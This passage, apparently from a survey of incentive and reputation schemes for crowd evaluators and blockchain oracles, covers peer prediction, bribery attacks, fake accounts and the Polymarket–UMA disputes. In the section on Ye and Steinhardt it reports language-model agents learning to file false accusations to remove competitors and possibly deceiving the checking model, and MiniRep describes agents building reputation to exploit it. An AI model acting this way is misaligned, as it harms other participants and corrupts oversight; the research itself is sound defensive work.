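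In this example, the assessor is right to give a correct "defective" and a correct "sound" the same credit, because they are equally good evidence of ability. But honest reporting requires more credit for the rarer answer. A requester could keep separate scores for estimating accuracy and setting pay, but evaluators will still try to raise their accuracy score if it determines who gets more work.

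Finer-grained reports don't solve the problem. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that when signals can take a continuous range of values, experts can't fully reveal what they saw except in special cases. In their main examples, experts shade their reports towards what the assessor already expects, because an extreme report looks more like the product of a noisy signal. The reports still convey some information, but only in coarse categories. Meloso ran a laboratory experiment on this kind of game in *Looking into Crystal Balls* and found that misreporting was common even where honesty could have been an equilibrium.

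A different way of awarding reputation can reverse the result. In *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, Horner and Onuchic consider a judge who has some information of her own and must choose between an expert who knows the truth and a quack who knows nothing. Under quite general conditions, there is an equilibrium in which the expert is honest and the judge favours more extreme claims. Her preference keeps the expert honest and does not lead to exaggeration, much as a larger reward for "defective" encourages an evaluator to report a rare defect.

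### When the verdict confirms the weight

Reputation based on agreement can also favor less accurate people, because the majority can be wrong. In the earlier example, 10% of items mislead a large majority. Someone who judges every item correctly therefore agrees with the majority on only 90% of items. Someone who predicts the popular mistake and repeats it agrees on 100% and earns a better reputation, although she is right on only 90%.

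Agreeing with others can also improve a reviewer's own position in a competition. Olckers and Walsh describe a proposal for ranking grant applications in which an applicant moves up if her reviews of other applications agree with the consensus.

A requester who also uses reputation to weight votes creates a feedback loop. Suppose half of all items are defective. Four honest evaluators are right 80% of the time, and three others always say "sound". With equal votes, the group calls a defective item "defective" only if all four honest evaluators spot the defect, which happens 41% of the time. The three who always say "sound" therefore agree with 79% of the verdicts, and each honest evaluator agrees with 71%.

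The requester now treats agreement as accuracy and applies the log-odds formula. Each of the three gets a weight of 1.35, for a total of 4.1, and each of the four honest evaluators gets 0.87, for a total of 3.5. The three now outweigh the four, so every verdict from then on is "sound". The honest evaluators agree with only half of these verdicts, so their weight falls to zero, while the three agree with all of them.

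Leaving out each evaluator's own vote when calculating her reputation doesn't help here. The three would match their references on 69% of items and the honest evaluators on 58%, because each of the three still has two allies in her reference. Known answers for some of the items would stop the three from earning reputation by agreeing with each other, since measured against the truth they are right half the time and get no weight.

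### Counting successes and failures

The simplest update rule counts. If an evaluator has v successes and f failures, her reputation is

(a + v) / (a + b + v + f)

where a and b are an imaginary starting record. Statisticians call this the mean of a beta distribution, and the rule is known as beta reputation. The requester decides what counts as a success, which might be a match with a majority or a confirmed answer.

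With RepVote's starting record of a = 2 and b = 1, ten straight failures would lower a newcomer's reputation from 0.67 to 0.15. The same ten failures would lower the reputation of someone with 100 successes and no failures only from 0.99 to 0.90. As the record grows, the count becomes a more reliable estimate, but it also reacts more slowly if the evaluator changes her behaviour.

### Witnet's fixed supply of reputation

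In *Witnet*, Sánchez de Pedro, Levi and Cuende (2017) propose a system in which one evaluator's gain is another's loss. Their draft describes a network of computers, called witnesses, that fetch information from websites for use in automated contracts. Several witnesses fetch the same information, and the network compares their claims. A witness with more reputation points is more likely to be assigned paid tasks and to earn the fees for adding records to the network's ledger, and its claims count for more.

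At the end of each period, called an epoch, the network updates the points:

1. It arranges the claims in a table, with a row for each witness and a column for each task.
2. It finds the pattern of disagreement that accounts for the most variation between witnesses, giving more influence to those with more reputation. This pattern is the first principal component.
3. It gives each witness a score for where her claims fall along that pattern, and uses the scores to move points from witnesses who contradicted the majority to those who agreed with it.
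4. It takes some points from everybody and shares them among the witnesses who did the epoch's tasks honestly.

The principal component is meant to expose collusion, since witnesses who make the same false claims create a strong pattern. But a single score can miss other errors. Suppose six witnesses with equal reputations handle the same four tasks. Three make no errors, one is wrong about tasks 1 and 2, and two are both wrong about tasks 3 and 4. Their scores are:

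| Witnesses | Errors | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Three | None | −0.32 |
| One | Tasks 1 and 2 | −0.95 |
| Two | Tasks 3 and 4 | 0.95 |

The lone witness made as many errors as each member of the pair, but is further from the pair than the accurate witnesses are. If the network moved points from the high end of this scale to the low end, that witness would gain the most. The method also can't distinguish collusion from shared expertise, so two specialists who correctly contradict everyone else would look the same as the pair.

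The general deduction in step 4 stops witnesses from relying on an old reputation. Each epoch, it multiplies a score R by 0.99 raised to the power log₁₀R, so a score of 10,000 loses about 4%, a score of 10 loses 1%, and a score of 1 loses nothing. In a simulation by Sánchez de Pedro and colleagues, a witness with 10,000 points who stopped working had 47 left after 200 epochs and fewer than 3 after 500 epochs (12.5 hours).

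This also helps newcomers catch up. They start with one point, because the draft assigns one to every possible account key. The designers argue that a fixed total protects the network against people who open many accounts. But someone who generates a thousand keys would start with a thousand points, so the protection seems to depend on making extra keys difficult or expensive to use.

### Building a reputation in order to spend it

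An evaluator may earn a reputation honestly and then use it to push through a false verdict. She has a reason to do so whenever the false verdict is worth more to her than the future income she would lose.

Some systems ignore everyone whose reputation is below a fixed threshold and trust everyone above it. Radanovic (2016), in *Elicitation and Aggregation of Crowd Information*, shows that this allows unlimited damage over time. A malicious participant can report honestly while her reputation is too low for her reports to count and lie once it is high enough, so the system uses only her false reports.

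His alternative adapts an earlier "influence limiter" for recommender systems. It requires a few trusted participants whose reports reveal how good the others' reports were:

1. Everybody starts with a small reputation r, such as 0.1.
2. When a report arrives, the system calculates its estimate with and without that report. It adopts the new estimate with probability r / (1 + r) and otherwise keeps the old one.
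3. When a trusted report arrives, the system scores each earlier report between −1 and 1, according to how much it improved or worsened the estimate, or would have done.
4. It multiplies each participant's reputation by 1 + h × score, where h is at most one half.

A participant's expected impact in one period is her score times the probability that the system uses her report. Call this D. The update in step 4 implies that

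log(1 + new r) = log(1 + old r) + log(1 + h × D)

The last term is at most h × D. Since reputation never falls below zero, the impacts can't add up to less than −r₀ / h, where r₀ is the starting reputation. With r₀ at 0.1 and h at one half, a participant's total expected impact can't fall below −0.2, however long she takes part and whatever strategy she uses, so she can do more damage only after doing roughly as much good.

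For example, suppose she earns a score of 0.1 in each of 50 periods. Her reputation rises from 0.1 to 1.15, and her reports improve the estimates by a total of about 1.35. If she then does as much harm as possible in every period, she causes damage of about 1.38, for a net effect of −0.03.

The guarantee is less useful if some items matter much more than others. In the example, her first harmful report has a 53% chance of being used. If it concerns the one item she cares about, 50 small improvements elsewhere may not make up for the harm. The guarantee also covers only the direct effect of her reports, since Radanovic assumes that they don't significantly reduce the value of what honest participants contribute. And because the limit applies to each identity, someone with 100 accounts can do 100 times as much damage.

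A low starting reputation limits that damage but makes newcomers wait to gain influence. With r₀ at 0.1, the system initially uses only 9% of a newcomer's reports. If she scores 0.1 every time, she needs about 47 periods before it uses half of them. Halving the starting reputation would halve the possible damage and add about 14 periods to the wait. Good participants' reputations grow exponentially, and Radanovic proves that the system also discards only a limited total amount of useful information from each of them.

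In *Limiting the Influence of Low Quality Information in Community Sensing*, Radanovic and Faltings (2016) tested the influence limiter on air pollution data for 116 places in Strasbourg. They simulated 40 sensors, 30 of them malicious, and one trusted sensor. Beta reputation with a threshold of 0.5 handled sensors that were honest for 1,000 periods and then always reported low pollution. It failed against three other strategies, in which sensors reported honestly again whenever their reputation fell below the threshold. The average loss per period stayed clearly above zero under these strategies and was still growing under two of them. With the influence limiter, the average loss was close to zero under all four strategies.

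In *MiniRep*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to detect the change in behaviour during the vote. Their system combines several language models' answers to the same question. In one of their examples, three models with high reputations give the same wrong answer to a geometry problem, while seven others give the right one. A vote weighted only by past performance could favour the wrong answer.

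MiniRep therefore adjusts each weight based on how far the current answer agrees with the others, a small language model's assessment of its content, and any signs of manipulation. It also caps the combined influence of agents that run on the same underlying model. Zhang and colleagues tested seven kinds of attack, two of which involved building a reputation first. On mathematics problems, MiniRep's accuracy under attack averaged 62%, compared with 54% for the best alternative. It beat every alternative in 84 of 112 attack conditions. But giving more weight to answers that agree with the others brings back some pressure to conform, and a single agent that is right when the rest are wrong may lose influence.

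### RepVote and false accusations

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt study evaluators that gain from accusing their competitors. In their simulations, language-model agents compete for rewards and can report one another for breaking the rules. An agent found to have broken the rules is removed and earns no further rewards.

Their RepVote rule uses the beta count with a starting reputation of 2/3:

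1. When an agent reports another, the system adds the reporter's reputation to the target's suspicion score.
2. Once that score reaches 2/3, a small language model checks the target's recent actions. One report from a newcomer is enough to trigger a check.
3. If the check confirms a violation, the system removes the target.
4. Every agent that contributed to the score gains a valid or an invalid report on its record, and the suspicion score returns to zero.

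Agents that make many false reports gradually lose the power to trigger checks, but an agent can keep its influence by mixing true reports with false ones. If a share p of its reports is false, its reputation settles at 1 − p, so it can lie in almost a third of its reports and still trigger a check on its own.

One remedy is to count each false report k times. The reputation then settles at

(1 − p) / (1 + (k − 1)p)

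With k = 3, the reputation of an agent that lies half the time settles at 0.25 instead of 0.50, and only agents that lie in fewer than one in seven reports stay above 2/3. An agent can therefore still lie occasionally and keep a high reputation. EscRepVote, the escalating version, prevents this by increasing the penalty with each false report. The first counts as k invalid reports, the second as 2k, the third as 3k and so on. The reputation of any agent that keeps making false reports at a steady rate eventually falls towards zero.

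Escalation also makes it harder for an agent to build a reputation and then exploit it. After 60 valid reports, an agent can make 30 false ones under RepVote before its reputation falls below 2/3. The limit drops to 10 if each false report counts three times, and to 4 under EscRepVote.

The drawback is that honest agents make mistakes too. These are the reputations after 100 reports, with k = 3:

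| Share of reports judged false | RepVote | Each false report counts three times | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| 10% | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.12 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.01 |

An honest agent that is wrong once in 20 reports falls below its starting reputation by its 120th report, so a system that runs for years would need to stop counting old mistakes.

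### How the rules performed

Ye and Steinhardt simulated three settings: marketing agents competing for attention on social media, chatbots competing for users, and fishing operators sharing a lake. Half of the agents in each setting were good and half were bad. One of the four kinds of bad agent had been trained on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations. The other three received prompts that ranged from an instruction to win at all costs to an explicit instruction to misuse the reporting system. Each of the 12 combinations of setting and bad agent ran eight times, for up to 15 rounds.

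The specially trained agents learned on their own that false reports could benefit them. When any report led to immediate removal, good agents were removed nearly as fast as bad ones in the social media and chatbot settings. In the fishing setting, the same kind of agent made mostly accurate reports, presumably because removing those who overfished left more fish for the rest.

Ye and Steinhardt measured how well each rule removed bad agents while sparing good ones, on a scale where 1 is no better than chance. Besides RepVote and EscRepVote, they tested immediate removal, a rule that checked every report, and Backfire, which also removed any agent whose report failed the check.

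EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations and beat RepVote in 10. Its scores ranged from 1.77 to 4.47. Backfire did best in five combinations, all with agents prompted to misuse reports, and reached 6.83 in one of them. But it scored only 0.72 with the specially trained chatbots, because it punished an honest mistake as severely as deliberate abuse. In 8 of the 12 combinations, EscRepVote also needed less checking than the rule that checked every report. In a smaller test of different values of k, k = 3 was best in six of nine combinations and k = 1 was never best.

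These reputations depend on the checker's findings and not on a majority, so bad agents can't confirm one another's false reports by outnumbering the good ones. The feedback loop that favoured the three evaluators who always said "sound" can't start. But the reputations now depend entirely on the checker's accuracy. If it wrongly rejects one in five true reports, a perfectly honest agent ends up in the 20% row of the table. Ye and Steinhardt note that a sophisticated attacker could also try to deceive the checker, which their simulations don't cover.

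A requester without a checker cannot use a majority instead. In the running example, an honest evaluator disagrees with a large, accurate majority on 20% of items, while someone who always says "sound" disagrees on only 10%. After 100 items, EscRepVote would give the honest evaluator a reputation of 0.12 and the one who always says "sound" a reputation of 0.36.

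## Evaluators with a stake in the verdict

The calculations so far apply to evaluators who care only about their pay and act alone. But an evaluator may own shares in the supplier, compete with it, or take money from someone who does. Whether this changes her report depends on how much she gains from a false verdict, how likely her vote is to produce it, and what she loses by lying.

### How much it takes to outweigh the payment

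Suppose Anna has read "defective" but gains G if the verdict is "sound". Her vote changes the verdict only if it is decisive, which happens with probability π. Matches on either answer pay the same, S is the spread, and an honest report matches the majority of the others with probability m. Lying then pays if

π × G > (2m − 1) × S

With an odd number of equal votes, her vote decides the verdict when the others are tied. The table assumes that half of all items are defective, that everyone else reports honestly and is right 80% of the time, and that the spread is one dollar.

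| Evaluators, including Anna | Chance that her vote decides | Cost of lying | Outside gain that makes lying pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32% | $0.36 | $1.13 |
| 5 | 15% | $0.48 | $3.09 |
| 11 | 2.6% | $0.58 | $22 |
| 21 | 0.2% | $0.60 | $294 |

A larger group protects the verdict mainly by making ties rare, since the cost of lying hardly changes.

When defects are rare, the payments deter hiding a defect more strongly than inventing one. Suppose 10% of items are defective, 11 people evaluate each item, and the requester pays evaluators for matching the majority, in inverse proportion to how often the majority gives that verdict. Matching on "defective" then pays $8.65, and matching on "sound" pays $1.13. A friend of the supplier who has judged an item defective would need an outside gain of about $74 to profit from hiding the defect. A competitor who has judged an item sound would need only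 about $26 to profit from inventing one, because the honest report earns so little.

A large reputation weight removes much of the protection. Suppose again that half of all items are defective, and that Anna votes alongside ten honest people, each with a weight of 1.

| Anna's weight | Chance that her vote decides | Outside gain that makes lying pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6% | $22 |
| 3 | 12% | $4.80 |
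| 5 | 32% | $1.79 |
| 7 | 62% | $0.92 |
| 11 | 100% | $0.58 |

The extra weight increases what Anna can expect to gain by lying but not what she loses, because her reference excludes her own vote. To offset this, her spread would have to grow by a larger factor than her weight. At a weight of 7, she would need a spread almost 24 times as large to be as hard to tempt as she was at a weight of 1.

At a weight of 11, even the 58 cents may disappear. As with the expert who distrusted a supplier, the others earn the most by voting the way they expect Anna to vote. If they know that she wants "sound" to win, they will vote "sound" too, and her lie will match her reference.

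### When everyone gains from the same lie

*Peer-Prediction in the Presence of Outcome Dependent Lying Incentives* (Goel, Filos-Ratsikas and Faltings, 2020) studies evaluators who all want the same false result. In its main example, a web service owes its customers a refund if it is too slow, and the customers report whether it was. Each customer receives R times the share of customers who complain. With n customers, one more complaint raises that share by 1/n, so a false complaint earns the customer who makes it R/n whatever the others do, and without any other payment everybody complains.

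The remedy is to add the Peer Truth Serum as a side payment. An evaluator whose report matches a peer's earns α × (1/frequency − 1), where frequency is the share of reports about similar services that give the same answer. An evaluator whose report doesn't match pays α.

In the running example, let "defective" stand for a complaint. A customer who has read "sound" expects her peer to say "sound" with probability 0.784, compared with 0.74 on average, and "defective" with probability 0.216, compared with 0.26. Honesty therefore earns her more in side payments than a false complaint by α × δ, where

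δ = 0.784/0.74 − 0.216/0.26 ≈ 0.23

Honesty is a strict equilibrium if α × δ exceeds R/n. With 100 customers (n) and a full refund (R) of $50, a false complaint earns 50 cents, so α must be above $2.20. At that level, honest customers receive an average refund of $13 and an average side payment of 37 cents. This saves the company about 73% compared with the $50 it would pay each customer if everybody complained.

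Everybody complaining is still an equilibrium, and it pays customers more than honesty does. Goel and colleagues prove that the company can't make honesty the more profitable of the two without paying out more than the full refunds. But it can break the equilibrium if some customers are honest whatever they are paid, even if it doesn't know who they are. Suppose 10% are honest and the rest always complain. "Sound" reports are then so rare that a match on one pays a lot. If α is above about $7.80, a customer who has read "sound" earns more by reporting it than by complaining.

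Goel and colleagues simulated the scheme with data that 339 users had collected on 5,825 web services. With about 40 reports per service, the savings were close to what they would be if everyone were honest without payment. The simulation specified who would lie, so it tests the scheme's cost but not whether people would respond to it.

The analysis covers only cases where the evaluators' interests all favor the same outcome and grow with the share of complaints. Goel and colleagues mention that a refund paid only above some threshold leads to different results. A majority verdict has such a threshold, so a lie can change the verdict only when the vote is close.

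Payments to evaluators also don't help if the interested party tampers with the item being evaluated. *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction* (Song, Rolandi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a landowner who dries the soil so that sensors overstate its carbon. If every sensor's reading shifts by the same amount, no score based on the readings can reveal the tampering.

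### Voters who want their own opinion to win

Riley considers evaluators who receive no payments and want the decision to match their own opinion. His example is a 2015 debate between Harvard students and prison inmates. Suppose each of three judges favours Harvard 40% of the time when Harvard is better, and favours the inmates 90% of the time when they are better. If the two teams are equally likely to be better, the majority picks the better team 66% of the time.

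Choosing the team with more support than the judges predicted raises this to 75%, provided the judges are honest. But a judge who favours Harvard can help it by predicting that no other judge will favour it. If all the judges exaggerate in this way, Harvard wins exactly when most of them favour it, so the method does no better than a simple majority.

Riley shows that this is a general problem for rules that treat both answers alike, treat all voters alike, and give opinionated voters a robust reason to be honest. If such a rule doesn't use chance, its verdict matches the majority's as long as every voter thinks someone else might disagree with her. Riley also searched numerically among rules that do use chance, and none that took predictions into account was as accurate as the majority.

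One of Riley's rules combines the level of support with the median prediction. It matches majority rule when all voters are strategic, and makes 25–50% fewer mistakes when half of them are honest regardless of their stake. Riley's result doesn't conflict with the refund scheme, because his rules can't pay or fine voters. It matters most where pay is absent or small compared with how much voters care about the verdict.

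### A bribe that costs nothing if it works

An outsider can create a stake for evaluators who have none. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes one method, which Buterin credits to Andrew Miller. Suppose an item is clearly defective, and voters earn one dollar (P) for matching the majority and nothing otherwise. A briber promises that if "sound" loses, he will pay $1.10 (P plus a small extra amount, epsilon) to everyone who voted for it. If "sound" wins, he pays nothing.

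| A voter's report | Most others say "defective" | Most others say "sound" |
|---|---|---|
| "Defective" | $1.00 | $0 |
| "Sound", without the bribe | $0 | $1.00 |
| "Sound", with the bribe | $1.10 | $1.00 |

With the bribe, "sound" pays more in both columns. Even a voter who is certain that the attack will fail earns ten cents more by supporting it. If the voters care only about money, they all say "sound" and collect the ordinary rewards, and the briber pays nothing.

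He does have to convince them that he would pay, for example by locking the money in a blockchain program. With 101 voters, at most 50 can be on the losing side, so he needs only $55 to cover every possible claim.

The bribe works because the voters' reports determine which answer counts as correct. If the requester checked reports against an answer key, winning the vote would not make "sound" correct, and the briber would have to compensate everyone who reported it.

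Penalties force the briber to promise more, since the promise must exceed the full difference between what a voter receives for matching the majority and what he loses for a mismatch. With a penalty of three dollars for a mismatch, the briber must promise more than four dollars. Buterin discusses a proposal by Paul Sztorc in which voters put down large deposits and the minority loses more the closer the vote is. The bribe still costs nothing if it succeeds, but the briber must show that he could cover those deposits.

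Another defence lets the next round of voters decide who was right in this one, so that an attacker would have to corrupt every later round too. But Buterin points out that if the attacker actually pays the voters in one future round, voters in every earlier round, back to the present one, have a reason to cooperate with the attacker.

Voters could also try to exploit the briber by agreeing that 51% will tell the truth and 49% will lie. The true verdict would win and the liars would collect the bribe. But each truthful voter would earn more by switching sides, so the agreement would collapse and "sound" would win.

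Buterin notes that Bitcoin is vulnerable to the same kind of attack and has survived, possibly because enough participants are honest for attackers to doubt that they would succeed. Voters who refuse the bribe lower the number of false votes and also raise the chance that the briber has to pay.

### Appeals and the price of a jury

The Accord court uses appeals to make bribery expensive. The first jury has 3 members, and successive appeals go to juries of 7, 15 and 31. The final ruling determines who gains and loses in every round, so a juror has an incentive to vote for the verdict she expects at the end.

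A briber who has to win all four rounds must bribe 2, 4, 8 and 16 jurors. Schuh puts the cost at 30 times the sum of a juror's fee and penalty. In his example, the fee is about $5 and the penalty is 200 units of the deposit currency, so at one dollar per unit the total is $6,150, more than the $2,000 at stake in the dispute. But bribing only the first jury costs $410, so the protection depends on the loser appealing. Schuh acknowledges that the attacker could pay the loser not to appeal.

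A conditional bribe could reduce these costs to zero. Schuh answers that the growing juries would still force the briber to pledge more, and that capturing the court would destroy the value of the briber's deposits there. A briber with no deposits wouldn't suffer that loss.

Jurors submit coded votes to keep them secret, but any juror can prove to a briber how she voted by revealing her vote and the random number used to code it. Schuh suggests a future rule that would let anyone who obtains this information before the deadline report it and earn a reward at the juror's expense.

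### Fake identities

A person who controls several accounts doesn't need to bribe anybody. Whether splitting one account into several increases her influence depends on how the system calculates weight. The table shows the effect of splitting one account into four that share its stake equally and always vote the same way.

| How weight is calculated | One account | Four accounts together |
|---|---|---|
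| One vote per account | 1 | 4 |
| Proportional to a stake of 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Square root of a stake of 100 | 10 | 20 |
| Stake of 100, with a cap of 25 per account | 25 | 100 |
| Log-odds of 80% accuracy | 1.39 | 5.55 |

Splitting money across several accounts helps an evaluator whenever small accounts get more weight per dollar than large ones. Rules that limit the power of the wealthy therefore encourage splitting, unless the system can tell who owns each account.

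Weights based on accuracy are especially vulnerable to a person who uses four accounts, because each account can be as accurate as a single one would be. Each account needs its own record, but the person can examine an item once and report on it from all four. The log-odds formula assumes that the accounts make independent errors, so it counts that person's judgment four times.

A person with extra accounts can also manipulate the leave-one-out majority. Suppose she holds three of the five accounts that judge an item. When one of her accounts is compared with the other four, two of those are also hers, so at worst the vote is tied. When an honest evaluator is compared with the other four, three of those are hers, so the honest evaluator disagrees with the majority whenever she lies.

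Splitting also gets around Accord's limit of one seat per account. Schuh calculates that someone who spreads 40% of all deposits over many accounts has a 35% chance of controlling a jury of three and a 13% chance of controlling a jury of 31. With 60% of the deposits, her chances are 65% and 87%, so a larger jury helps her instead of hindering her. A court can require each account to hold a credential, such as proof that its owner is a unique person, but this only works if the issuer is careful.

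### How token votes pay and penalise

Blockchain systems often need facts about the outside world, such as who won an election, and some obtain them by paying token holders to vote. *ASTRAEA* (Adler, Berryhill and colleagues, 2018) describes a design with two roles. Voters put up a small stake before the system assigns them a random statement to judge. Certifiers choose a statement and place a large stake on whether it is true. Both kinds of vote count in proportion to stake, so splitting a stake across accounts doesn't help.

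If voters and certifiers reach the same verdict, the voters who supported it share a bounty and the certifiers who supported it share a payment from a separate pool. Everybody who opposed it loses their stake. If the two groups disagree, or nobody certifies the statement, voters neither gain nor lose, and any certifiers lose their stakes.

Random assignment makes it hard to target a particular statement. With 20 equal votes per statement and honest voters who are right 80% of the time, an attacker who casts a quarter of all votes has a 13% chance of forcing the wrong verdict on a chosen statement. With 100 votes per statement, the chance falls to 1.7%. A briber can still publicly promise money to whoever is assigned the statement.

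If most statements are true, voters might always say "true". Adler and colleagues try to prevent this by paying certifiers from separate pools for true and false statements. The pool for the more common answer drains faster, so certifying the rarer answer pays better. Adler and colleagues expect certifiers to end up certifying about as many false statements as true ones. Voters earn money only on certified statements, so those who always say "true" would then be right about half the time. The argument is informal, but the principle is the same as in the Peer Truth Serum.

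Williams and Peterson (2019), in *Decentralized Common Knowledge Oracles*, object to all schemes that reward agreement with the majority, because a coalition large enough to win with a lie earns the reward. They analyse the forking approach associated with Augur, a prediction market that Peterson helped design. In its simplest form:

1. Token holders earn fees from the people who use the service.
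2. They vote on an answer, and the answer with the most tokens behind it wins.
3. Before the next question, users remove from the fee-earning pool every token whose owner lied or abstained.

A lie can still win, but the tokens used to vote for it lose their income and therefore most of their value. Suppose the pool is worth $100 million and tokens removed from it are worthless. Forcing a false answer requires at least half of the tokens, so it destroys at least $50 million. The vote is safe if token holders would gain less than that in total from the lie. A conditional bribe is no longer free, because voters who help a lie win lose the value of their tokens.

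Users must pay enough in fees to keep the pool sufficiently valuable. Suppose the service charges a percentage of all bets, the amount bet is the same each time, and investors expect a yearly return Y from tokens. The fee must then exceed 2Y/n, where n is the number of votes per year. With monthly votes and an expected return of 30%, the minimum is 5% of every bet. With weekly votes and an expected return of 25%, it is about 1%.

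Williams and Peterson identify two weaknesses. People can place side bets elsewhere on the same answer, which increases the gain from a lie but contributes no fees. They call this the "parasite problem" and suspect it has no solution. The approach also relies on later users punishing lies. In any single round, users have no financial reason to punish lies rather than the truth, although they would have little reason to use a service they expected to be dishonest.

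Voting on every question would be slow, so Williams and Peterson also describe versions in which a proposed answer stands unless someone puts up money to dispute it.

Schuh reports that Kleros, the jury service on which Accord is modelled, has settled more than 1,000 disputes since 2019. Kleros has a token fork as a last defence against someone who buys a majority. Accord has no fork, but each court can use a different deposit currency, so that buying control of one doesn't give control of the rest.

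### The Ukraine minerals market

At UMA, too, a proposed answer stands unless somebody disputes it. A dispute goes to all token holders, not to a randomly drawn jury. UMA's best-known client is Polymarket, where people bet on news events.

In March 2025, a voter with about 25% of UMA's voting power swung a $7 million market on Polymarket about whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States. The market resolved to "yes" although the two sides had reached no agreement, and when users challenged this, the voter cast enough "yes" votes to keep the result in place (Web3 Is Going Just Great, *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*). According to Cryptonewz (2025), Polymarket admitted that the market had resolved too soon, but denied that this was a "market failure" that would justify refunds.

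In August 2025, UMA restricted who can propose answers for Polymarket. Catenaa's *UMA to Limit Polymarket Resolution Proposals to Whitelisted Users to Reduce Disputes* (2025) puts the number of approved addresses at 37. Many earlier proposals had been premature, according to The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties*. The change should reduce bad proposals, but anyone can still dispute a proposal, and the change doesn't affect who votes on disputes or how much each vote counts. OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit* describes later controls that let administrators adjust deposits and restrict who can finalise a result.

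A later *Wall Street Journal* analysis, summarised in Finance Magnates' *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had money on the outcome, and in most disputes the ten largest accounts held more than half of the votes. readon's *Strange Judges* describes a former member of a committee that casts about 8% of the votes on behalf of smaller holders. He denied wrongdoing but acknowledged routinely betting on disputed contracts while voting on them.

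Having a bet doesn't prove that someone voted dishonestly, and a person who follows a market closely may be better informed. But in Anna's case, large weights combined with outside stakes left little to lose by lying.

Polymarket says only 0.2% of its contracts lead to a UMA vote, according to Yellow's *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Ghost Returns As Israel Bet Sparks Outrage*. But Briefs' *Nine Anonymous Wallets Now Decide $5 Billion In Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that the 230 contracts contested in April 2026 had a trading volume of more than $1 billion. In June, Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, described a dispute over whether an interim agreement between the United States and Iran counted as a "permanent" end to hostilities. Nine token holders controlled half of the voting power. Part of the difficulty was that honest voters could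 disagree about what "permanent" meant.

*Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) covers a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's way of settling bets is open to manipulation. Polymarket may eventually replace UMA's votes with a system based on its own token (The Paypers, *Polymarket overhauls exchange infrastructure, launches USDC-backed Polymarket USD token*), but that alone wouldn't stop bettors from voting.

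### Weight that can be bought and weight that must be earned

Someone who wants to control one verdict can buy tokens after the dispute begins and sell them after the verdict, so the attack costs her only what she loses on the resale. If a court holds deposits worth $10 million, half of them cost about $5 million. If the tokens keep 90% of their value after the false verdict, she loses only $500,000. Schuh notes that an attacker also recovers some of the cost by collecting fees and other people's penalties. Forking is designed to prevent a profitable resale, but it works only if the market follows the honest version.

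Reputation takes time to earn, so an attacker can't acquire it quickly unless existing members sell their accounts or votes. If the requester scores past votes against known answers, reputation also reflects accuracy, whereas a stake mainly reflects wealth. But fake accounts can copy one person's accuracy, and an evaluator may build up a reputation in order to exploit it in a single vote.

Reputation also deters a lie only if the evaluator would lose more than she expects to gain, so a reputation earned on small items can't protect a verdict worth thousands of dollars. Suppose Anna's weight of 7 earns her an extra dollar per item, which is worth $99 today if she values each item's income at 99% of the one before. Even if one lie would cost her all of this, an outside gain of about $160 would make it worthwhile, given her 62% chance of deciding the verdict.

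A requester can combine the two kinds of weight by asking experienced evaluators for a deposit as well. The deposit can grow with the value of the item, which a reputation can't do at short notice. She can also refuse items worth more than the cost of corrupting the vote, as Schuh advises users of Accord to do. But she may not know how much other people have bet on the answer to a public question.

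## Experiments with people and with language models

The calculations so far assume that evaluators work out which report pays best and then send it. Real people may be honest out of habit, misunderstand the payment rule, or find a strategy that the rule's designers overlooked. Language models don't spend money, so a payment affects them only if somebody uses it to train them or to adjust their answers.

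### A game about candy

The best-known experiment found that people were more honest under flat pay than under peer prediction. In *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014), 1,988 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers played a game with a Halloween story. Some children visit the same house, and each secretly receives one candy, either M&M's or gummy bears. Half of all houses give M&M's 20% of the time, and the other half give them 70% of the time. A clown then asks the children what they got and pays them according to what they say.

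Groups of three or four played 20 or 30 rounds with the same partners. They couldn't talk, but they saw a summary of the others' claims after each round. Each player received a dollar for taking part plus a bonus equal to her average payment per round. A fifth set of players played alone for a flat 90 cents per round.

| Payment depends on | Average pay if all are honest | Pay if all give the same answer | Games that ended with everyone honest |
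|---|---|---|---|
| One random peer, with more for M&M's | $0.91 | $1.50 (M&M's) or $1.20 (gummy bears) | At most 5% |
| One random peer, with equal rewards | $0.98 | $1.50 | Under 4% |
| All three peers, so that unanimity is not an equilibrium | $0.90 | $0.80 | None |
| All three peers, with very low pay for unanimity | $0.50 | $0.15 | None |

Honesty was an equilibrium under all four rules. With equal rewards, for example, a player with M&M's had a 59% chance of matching an honest peer, and one with gummy bears had a 66% chance. But many groups moved towards a single answer. Under the first rule, the share of games in which everybody claimed M&M's rose from 8% to about 46%. Players earned $1.13 per round on average under this rule, more than they would have by being honest.

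When gummy bears and M&M's paid the same, players settled on gummy bears in 36% of the games. Gummy bears were slightly more common, at 55% of all candies, and some players said afterwards that this was why they chose them. A small difference in base rates can therefore be enough for a group to coordinate on one answer without discussion.

The two rules that used all three peers stopped groups from settling on one answer, but players didn't become honest. Under the third rule, more than half the players used a strategy close to tossing a coin, possibly because the payment table was too complicated to find a better one. Under the fourth, about a quarter ended up claiming M&M's every time. Two thirds of the players with flat pay were honest in every round.

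Kong and colleagues raise two objections. Reporting the candy took almost no effort, and the players knew the payments but nobody had told them that honesty was an equilibrium, which a real requester would want to explain. Instead, the instructions stressed that players could claim either candy and that the clown couldn't check their claims.

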